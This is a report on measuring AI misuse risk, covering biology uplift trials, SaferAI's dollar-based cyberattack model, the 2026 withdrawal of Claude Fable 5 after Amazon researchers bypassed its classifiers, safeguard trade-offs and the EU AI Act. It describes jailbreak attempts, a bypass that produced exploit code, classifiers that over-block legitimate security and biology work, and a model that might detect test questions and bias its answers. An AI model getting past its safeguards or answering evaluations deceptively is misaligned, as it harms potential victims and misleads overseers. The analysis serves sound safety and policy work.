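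Expected harm also depends on how many people an outbreak would kill, which trials of laboratory skill can't measure. The rise from 0.3% to 0.7% is an extra four chances in a thousand, which would add 400 expected deaths for the year if the outbreak killed 100,000 people and 40,000 if it killed ten million.

### Experts, new models and real attackers

A small uplift for a trained biologist could be more dangerous than a large one for a novice, because the biologist starts much closer to success. The invented example below shows how this could happen.

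| | People who try | Chance of success without a model | Chance with a model | Added successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| Experts | 10 | 10% | 15% | 0.5 |

In this example, the experts' chance of success rises by half and the novices' rises fivefold, but the experts add more to the expected number of successes. With a thousand novices instead of a hundred, the novices would add more. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is a reason to study both groups.

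Righetti, a co-author of Active Site's trial, notes that it addressed only one threat model, meaning one account of who might cause harm and how. Trials with expert teams are harder to run because researchers would have to recruit busy specialists, decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and supervise research that could itself be dangerous.

Trials also take longer than the gaps between new models. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, to check whether the cheaper tests still predict what people can do. If a trial found a problem, a company could tighten its safeguards, but Righetti acknowledges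 that this would not work for releases that can't be reversed, such as open-weight models.

Trials may overstate or understate the effect of models on real attackers. An attacker might have more than eight weeks, get better at using AI, or use tools that others had built around a model. In the trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used models more did better at growing cells.

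The trial was easier than real life in other respects. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, half were studying biological subjects, and nobody had to work in secret. Both groups had these advantages, which probably made success more common than it would be outside the trial. It is much harder to say whether they made the difference between the groups larger or smaller.

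### When the person helped is a legitimate researcher

All of these studies count a larger effect as worse. If Active Site had recruited the same students for a study of science teaching, it would have reported their greater success at growing cells as a benefit. A simple formula shows what an uplift trial leaves out:

net value = added successes × (legitimate share × benefit of each − harmful share × harm of each)

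A trial estimates how many successes a model adds. Whether the total is positive or negative depends on the part in brackets, which covers who the users are and what they do. Doubling the uplift would double the total but not change its sign.

This assumes the model helps both kinds of user equally, which is unlikely. Trained people with colleagues and equipment do most legitimate biology, and a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much a model would help these people. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Scientific American, September 2026) that researchers use AI a great deal, but that it helps less in the laboratory.

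Tests of the models themselves support the same conclusion. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The criteria were based on the laboratories' actual decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well and that one-sentence hints showed they had much of the knowledge they needed.

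Developers are working to make models better at laboratory work. On November 6, 2026, the same day that Rodriguez and colleagues warned that newer models might help novices more, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI wants its models to improve at these tasks so that they can help scientists understand diseases and develop treatments. The two publications concern much the same ability, used by novices in one case and by scientists in the other.

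Safeguards can change the balance between harm and benefit if they stop more harmful users than legitimate ones. Righetti advises companies to develop them before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because it takes time to make a filter refuse fewer ordinary scientific questions. Scale AI suggests that plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions may deter attackers better than refusals, which are easy to recognise and work around. But a legitimate researcher whose question looked suspicious might trust a wrong answer and spend weeks on an experiment that cannot work, whereas after a refusal they could look elsewhere.

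## Cyberattacks: an attempt to state AI risk in dollars

In the biology forecasts, each person went from laboratory skill to the chance of an outbreak in a single judgement, so it was hard to see which part of the reasoning people disagreed about. For cyberattacks, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have split the equivalent judgement into parts and stated the result in dollars a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

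AI companies mostly base their safety thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the harm they expect from it. The SaferAI team would like to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level, annual damage will exceed $1 billion, with 90% confidence. A regulator could compare such a figure with a limit. US aviation guidance sets a limit of this kind, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

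### From a scenario to a sum of money

For each kind of attack, the method multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. The categories they suggest allow 560 combinations, and they keep those that are realistic, have been common in the past, or in which they expect AI to make a difference. In one of the nine scenarios, a crime group of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

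Next, the researchers break the scenario into parameters that an expert can estimate. They split the chance of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 objectives that attackers may have. The attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so they multiply the stages' chances of success. Each stage is easier to estimate than the whole attack, but the list may leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate.

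The third step is to set a baseline by estimating every parameter for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. The estimates come from incident reports, police and security company data, and past cases, and a specialist reviews them. For the ransomware scenario, the baseline chances are about 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for encrypting the files. Their product is about 11%, leaving out stages that nearly always succeed. If AI raised each of the five by only a tenth (60% to 66%, and so on), the product would rise by 61%, to almost 18%.

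The researchers then choose two benchmarks as indicators of an AI model's capability. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward. Trials with people would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can trick someone into giving up a password, so the estimates for that kind of step rely on extrapolation.

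In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the parameters through expert elicitation. They imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimate how likely the crime group would be to get through a stage of the attack with full access to that model. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They discuss one another's answers, then revise their own. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware scenario alone required each expert to answer 50 such questions, covering five tasks for each of ten parameters.

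The last step combines the experts' answers by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible results.

### An invented example

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 |
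| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $10.0 million | $23.8 million | × 2.4 |

The marginal risk in this example is $13.8 million a year. No factor rises by more than half, but the total more than doubles.

The uncertainties in the factors multiply too. Suppose we are 90% sure that each factor in the AI column lies between half and twice the value shown, with errors in either direction equally likely. If the four errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for the total runs from about a quarter of the central figure to four times it, or $6 million to $95 million. If the errors all go the same way, the range is $1.5 million to $380 million.

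The average loss also changes, because high outcomes add more dollars than low ones take away. With the same central estimate for every factor, the average is about $34 million if the errors are independent and $98 million if they all go the same way. Any "expected" loss from such a model therefore depends on an assumption about how the errors are related.

The 2.4-fold increase can be more reliable than either of the dollar figures it comes from, because if we have miscounted the attackers, we have probably miscounted them in both columns. So the fact that both ranges include the $10 million baseline doesn't mean that AI could easily have no effect.

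### Nine kinds of attack

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals designs for missiles and aircraft. The others include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of electricity networks. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk from each one for the best AI models of October 2025 and for a hypothetical model that could reliably do all the benchmark tasks.

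With the 2025 models, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimates took into account that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall is an artefact of the ranges used, which were wide and lopsided for some baselines and often narrower and more symmetrical for AI-assisted attacks. As in the invented example, that difference changes the average even when the best guess stays the same.

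Expected damage was generally much higher with the hypothetical model. Those estimates are presumably the better guide to today's models, because AI has improved so much at hacking since October 2025.

No single factor explained the increases, and one that mattered a great deal in one scenario often mattered little in another, or even fell. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. The reasoning was that extra attacks need more infrastructure and attract more police attention. Among the stages of an attack, AI seemed to help most with getting into the system, running malicious code and doing the final damage, although this also varied.

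The intervals were wide and usually grew as the assumed AI became more capable. In the ransomware scenario, a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average total from the human experts' estimates above at least three quarters of the simulated totals. Murray and colleagues' error bars cover only the middle half of the simulated results, so they are much narrower than the usual 90% or 95% intervals would be.

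### Planted errors and simulated experts

To check their review process, Murray and colleagues planted errors in three of the twelve baseline probabilities for a ransomware attack, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent everything to a cybersecurity expert.

| Stage | Original best guess | Planted value | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
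| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The expert disagreed with all three planted values, and the team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, the changes to the values were large, and two of his objections were mild. A reviewer who found most estimates a little high would have raised those two anyway. The test also covered only the baseline, for which there is some history to consult, and not the effect of AI.

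Most of the estimates of AI's effect came from an AI model. Because a full round with human experts takes weeks or months, the nine experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against a smaller company. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

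Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts' estimates with human ones for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. Since the method multiplies the factors, an estimate that is 70% too low for one of them makes the total 70% too low. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

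The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because the five roles were similar. They sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI model, although the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. Some of the experts furthest from the group's view were no less confident than the others.

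Agreement between people and AI would not show that either is right, because nobody has measured the true values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that using language models to estimate the risks of language models is circular. A more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and give biased answers.

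### What numbers make it possible to dispute

The best argument for such estimates is that they show people exactly what they disagree about. In SaferAI's discussion, some experts doubted that AI would create many new ransomware attackers, because the main barrier is not technical. For example, LockBit, a criminal group that supplies ransomware to others, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, freely available code, although a victim may not take an unknown group's threats seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

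These people might all agree with a report that said only that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware. When the report gives a number of attackers, a sceptic can replace it with another and see how much the total changes. If the total hardly changes, the dispute matters less than it seemed to, but if it changes a great deal, the number of attackers is a good subject for the next study.

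Actual losses can also show that a numerical estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses did not change, somebody should review the model. In one scenario, they predict that each attacker will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once AI can do nearly all the tasks in BountyBench, an increase large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

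In practice, such a test would be hard to interpret because other things also change. Notes in the cyber paper give an average LockBit ransom of about $53,000 per US attack between 2020 and early 2023, $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. Police disrupted the group in February 2024. A tenfold fall in one factor could easily hide the effect of AI on the other three. AI models also keep improving while analysts collect the data, so it is hard to attribute a change to any one model.

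The estimates would be easier to test one stage at a time. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions, before the results are known, for trials in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues recommend similar checks. These could show how well experts infer people's success from benchmark scores, though they would not validate a figure in dollars. There is some reason for caution about such predictions, since most of the biosecurity forecasters expected novices to do better in the laboratory than the novices did.

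### Thin data and missing attacks

Data on how often each stage of an attack succeeds, for a given kind of attacker and victim, are rare because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often hide attacks or never discover them. Jackson and colleagues point out that as AI becomes a normal part of hacking, there will be no new data on attackers who work without it, so the baseline will probably become even harder to establish.

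Even the total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asks whether companies should act when AI seems likely to raise cybercrime by, say, 10%. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a 10% rise could add $20 billion or $90 billion.

The nine scenarios also do not cover all the risk from cyberattacks. None of them involves computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite methods of breaking into systems, worms that destroy data could plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. In a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, the median estimate of the chance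 that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed this ability was widely available. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and the figures depend on an assumption about what AI can do. Still, they show that leaving out one scenario can omit a large amount of damage from the total.

An attack that nobody has yet tried is even harder to include. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, any percentage increase leaves it at zero, so the experts have to invent the AI-assisted figure.

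For these reasons, participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can help in choosing between two defences, but it cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. Yet the figure for any one scenario could also be too high. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model's abilities and that defenders do not respond. It argues that people still find ways around safeguards and that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. But a safeguard that denied AI to half of the attackers in the invented example would roughly halve the $13.8 million increase. It is therefore unclear whether a sum over the nine scenarios would be too low or too high.

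The estimates are also less reliable for very large losses. The experts give ranges for the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to account for rare disasters when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues think their totals are probably too low where such disasters matter, and that researchers should model these disasters separately.

Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail to a risk model can create "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. More parameters also mean more relationships to estimate, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45. Most risk models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI partly accounts for this dependence by linking the estimates to the same benchmarks and taking all the values in each simulated total from one expert.

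Jackson and colleagues would rather have several models, built on different assumptions, than one elaborate model. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, but both might show that the same defence would prevent the most damage. That would be enough to decide how to spend a security budget, though not to enforce a legal limit in dollars. Malcolm Murray, the lead author of both SaferAI papers, also co-wrote the Jackson paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project. The SaferAI team advises against using its exact figures for decisions and suggests relative comparisons instead. That seems right, especially for the eight scenarios in which an AI model, rather than a panel of human experts, estimated AI's effect.

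### Nine answers for one model

SaferAI's calculations use only one kind of information about an AI model, its scores on two benchmarks. The other inputs describe attackers, victims, defences and money. The calculations break the question of how dangerous a model is into many narrower ones, such as how often a ten-person crime group with that model would get into a company with 100 employees. The answers differ a great deal. For example, the same AI was expected to attract more ransomware attackers to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. Anyone combining the answers from nine scenarios into one verdict on the model would have to decide which other attacks each scenario represents.

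The method applies only when somebody starts an attack, the attack follows a series of steps, and the harm can be measured. Murray and colleagues think it could also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it covers harms that build up through many effects over time, such as job losses. Even for cyberattacks, they count only economic damage. If an attack closed a hospital, the bill for restoring its computers would count, but a patient's death would not, unless somebody first put a dollar value on it.

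The method also estimates only harm, and only for a few of the uses in the weighted sum. It leaves out use by defenders, even when that would change one of the four factors. In the invented example, if companies used the same AI to repair their software and cut the attackers' chance of success from 15% to 6%, annual damage would be $9.5 million, slightly less than without AI. BountyBench tests models on both finding and repairing flaws, but SaferAI used only the scores for finding them. Two models with the same scores for finding flaws would therefore receive the same estimate, even if one was much better at repairing them.

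## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The ability to find software flaws helps people who repair software as well as those who attack it. In June 2026, the US government had to judge a product with this ability that was already on the market, and it decided in about a day.

### One model, two products

On June 9, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had started the project in April so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had equally capable AI. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted.

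Fable's main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Before the release, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of the blocked abilities. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic said completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

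Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, officials pressed Anthropic to take the model down. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives two versions of that conversation. A senior White House official described "begging them for hours to work with us", while a person close to Anthropic described a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

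That evening, a letter from the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

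### The government's case

The Commerce Department did not publish technical grounds for its decision, so outsiders had no threat model to examine. Its letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which of those uses the models made possible, and that it covered foreign nationals from every country.

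Officials also told journalists that they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to Politico. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which sets out both sides, quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, Fable's safeguards had failed badly. Anthropic denies it, and the officials did not release evidence that would settle the matter.

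Another possible reason for the order was concern about Chinese access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the decision, who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The claim comes from a single unnamed source, but it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which never had Fable's safeguards and so was made no more dangerous by a way around them.

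Support from outside the government was mostly for its authority to act. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that restrictions on such models may sometimes be justified, but he objected to how the administration made this decision. The five other companies' findings might support the decision on technical grounds, but they are not public either.

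Public evidence alone supports a reasonable argument for caution. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, researchers had got past one of its safeguards within days, and AISI had made progress towards a more general method. Officials could not know how far a determined attacker would get in another week. Withdrawing Fable was also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

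### How much the bypass added

Anthropic's reply was about marginal risk. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other people can use most of these models and could repeat the test if they had Amazon's report.

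One outsider, Katie Moussouris, read the report at Anthropic's request. She runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the report described ordinary defensive work and that no fix could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She also recalled that in 2013 an international agreement on export controls had defined "intrusion software" so broadly that the definition covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

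Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos signed early, and by June 16 nearly 150 security leaders had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. Moussouris said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter is good evidence of how practitioners regard these tools, but it isn't an independent check of the finding.

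The letter's two main claims are also in some tension. If attackers gained little from Fable because other models can do the same things, then defenders could use those other models too. The signatories also mention that Fable's strict safeguards had become a joke among security workers on the day it launched. The claims fit together better if they are about different products. Stamos told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. If so, the bypass gave attackers little that was new, and the defenders who lost most were the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. But the order did not name the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered nearly as good, so partners who could go back to it would have lost much less.

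Officials and Anthropic were also assessing different things. An administration official told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This is an absolute standard, and it applies to the underlying model. Anthropic was assessing the public product, safeguards included, and comparing it with what people could already get elsewhere. A rough formula connects the two views:

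added risk of Fable = (chance of a broad bypass × harm that Mythos-level abilities would add) + harm added by narrow bypasses

Anthropic's tests are evidence that the last term was small, at least for the bypass that Amazon found. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a broad one. A narrow bypass within days might be a sign that a broad one will follow, or it might be normal for any safeguard under heavy testing. This seems to be the main factual disagreement, and neither side published an estimate.

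The value of Mythos-level abilities to an attacker was also uncertain, because competitors were close behind. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded more often. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security while GPT-5.5 remained available. That may be too strong, since an attacker would much prefer a model that succeeds more often, but the test suggests that Mythos was ahead mainly in reliability.

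### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The evidence of benefit comes mostly from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software, most of them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox result is some of the more useful evidence because it includes a comparison and counts repairs. The two versions may have contained different numbers of flaws, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

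Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table shows what had happened to the high- and critical-severity flaws by May 22.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
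| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to receive unchecked. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, of which 97, or about 6%, had been repaired.

These shares were bound to be low so early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic also describes repair as a bottleneck, since serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average and some maintainers asked the company to report them more slowly. Finding a flaw protects users only once somebody repairs it and they install the update. Anthropic warns of new risks while AI finds flaws quickly and people repair them slowly.

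Because of this bottleneck, the 18-day shutdown might have delayed few repairs to open-source software. In May, Anthropic already had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. The shutdown probably did more harm to companies repairing their own code, which do not have to wait for volunteers, but some of them could manage with a public model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it.

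To turn a count of flaws into a measure of attacks prevented, someone would have to estimate how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used, and how much damage they would have done. SaferAI's dollar estimates don't help, because they leave out defenders' use of AI. Anthropic counted flaws and officials described a threat, but neither they nor the open letter's signatories appear to have published an estimate comparing the benefit with the risk.

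Much of the loss from either withdrawing the model or keeping it available would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Flaws in widely used software and attacks that use Claude can both affect people who have never heard of it. Foreign partners in Glasswing also had to wait longer for access than the US organisations that regained it on June 26. A government that counts only harm to its own country might accept the delay, but an assessment of the model's total harm and benefit should include foreign partners.

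### A wider safety margin

To get Fable back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often, so the published figures cover only the classifier's effectiveness against that one technique.

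Because harmful and harmless requests can look alike, Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more harmful requests, and some bypasses will get a user only as far as the harmless requests inside it. Fable launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests about security are harmful. With invented error rates, the choice might look like this:

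| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,998 of 99,900 (2%) | 9,990 of 99,900 (10%) |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 7,992 more harmless ones, or 888 for each extra harmful request it stops. The margin is worth having if allowing a harmful request does more than 888 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. An attack on a hospital could easily do that much damage, but a prank on a personal website could easily do less.

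Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, so a programmer whose ordinary question is blocked by mistake still gets a good answer. But this also weakens the new classifier as a remedy, because Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, someone using the reported technique might get much the same help as before. The classifier makes more sense as an extra obstacle to larger bypasses, or as a condition for ending the dispute, than as a way of withholding this particular information.

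The safeguards also burden some users more than others. Anthropic said at the launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If 2% of sessions involved security work, the classifiers could divert all of them and the average could still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable passed his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8. A figure for each profession would be more informative than the average.

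Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research. When Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

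A developer can achieve such reductions by training a classifier to better distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, which might reduce both kinds of error, or by accepting more risk. Anthropic says it rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice and checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. But the August announcement doesn't give the number of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers missed, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

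### Deciding without an agreed measure

Some of the disputed questions were easy to test. A government laboratory with Amazon's report could probably have found out within days whether weaker models produced the same results. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, later said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. A short pause with a stated test might have given the government most of the protection it wanted with less disruption. It is harder to say what Anthropic should have done in the hours it had, if officials really gave it no details.

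Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary of their view is accurate, the order did not follow from a general finding by those testers that Fable's protections were weak.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this would have given officials and Anthropic something more specific to argue about than whether the company was being "serious". But the first criterion measures marginal risk against a moving baseline, so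 an official who cares about absolute danger could reject a low score for the same reason officials rejected Anthropic's argument in June.

On June 2, before the dispute, President Trump ordered agencies to build a framework by August 1 for companies to voluntarily share advanced models for review before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Earlier access would give evaluators more time, but it might not have prevented the dispute by itself. The administration and AISI had both reviewed Fable before its release, and people close to Anthropic say the government did not object. Reviewers also need to decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

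In a letter of June 18, House members asked the Commerce Department how it evaluates models and what distinguishes the restricted ones from others with overlapping capabilities (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that the controls were a step towards objective, government-wide standards (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In August, senators were still raising "serious concerns" about process and transparency (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*). Developers can check their models against a standard only if the government publishes it, including the threshold for withdrawing a model.

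## Uses and models in law: the EU AI Act and a California lawsuit

The European Union wrote its AI Act, which became law in 2024, before it had a dispute over a particular model. The Act has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added the second set late, after they realised the first did not fit products like ChatGPT.

### Sorting AI by intended purpose

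The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few practices, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems and placed few requirements on most other AI. A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose. The final Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

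*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this idea to product safety law and to the AI systems debated in the late 2010s. One notorious example was COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Such a program performs one task, so a regulator can ask how well it performs and whom it treats unfairly.

The final Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Companies that supply AI for these uses must manage risks, keep records, check their data and allow for human oversight. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

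The list mostly covers decisions that people make about others. In education, it includes software that decides admissions, marks students' work or watches for cheating. It also covers systems that assess what students have learned in order to steer their learning, so it might well include a tutor like the one in Taiwan that raised test scores by adapting the order of practice problems. It probably doesn't include a plain chatbot that pupils use to copy homework answers, such as GPT Base, even though GPT Base lowered exam scores in Turkey.

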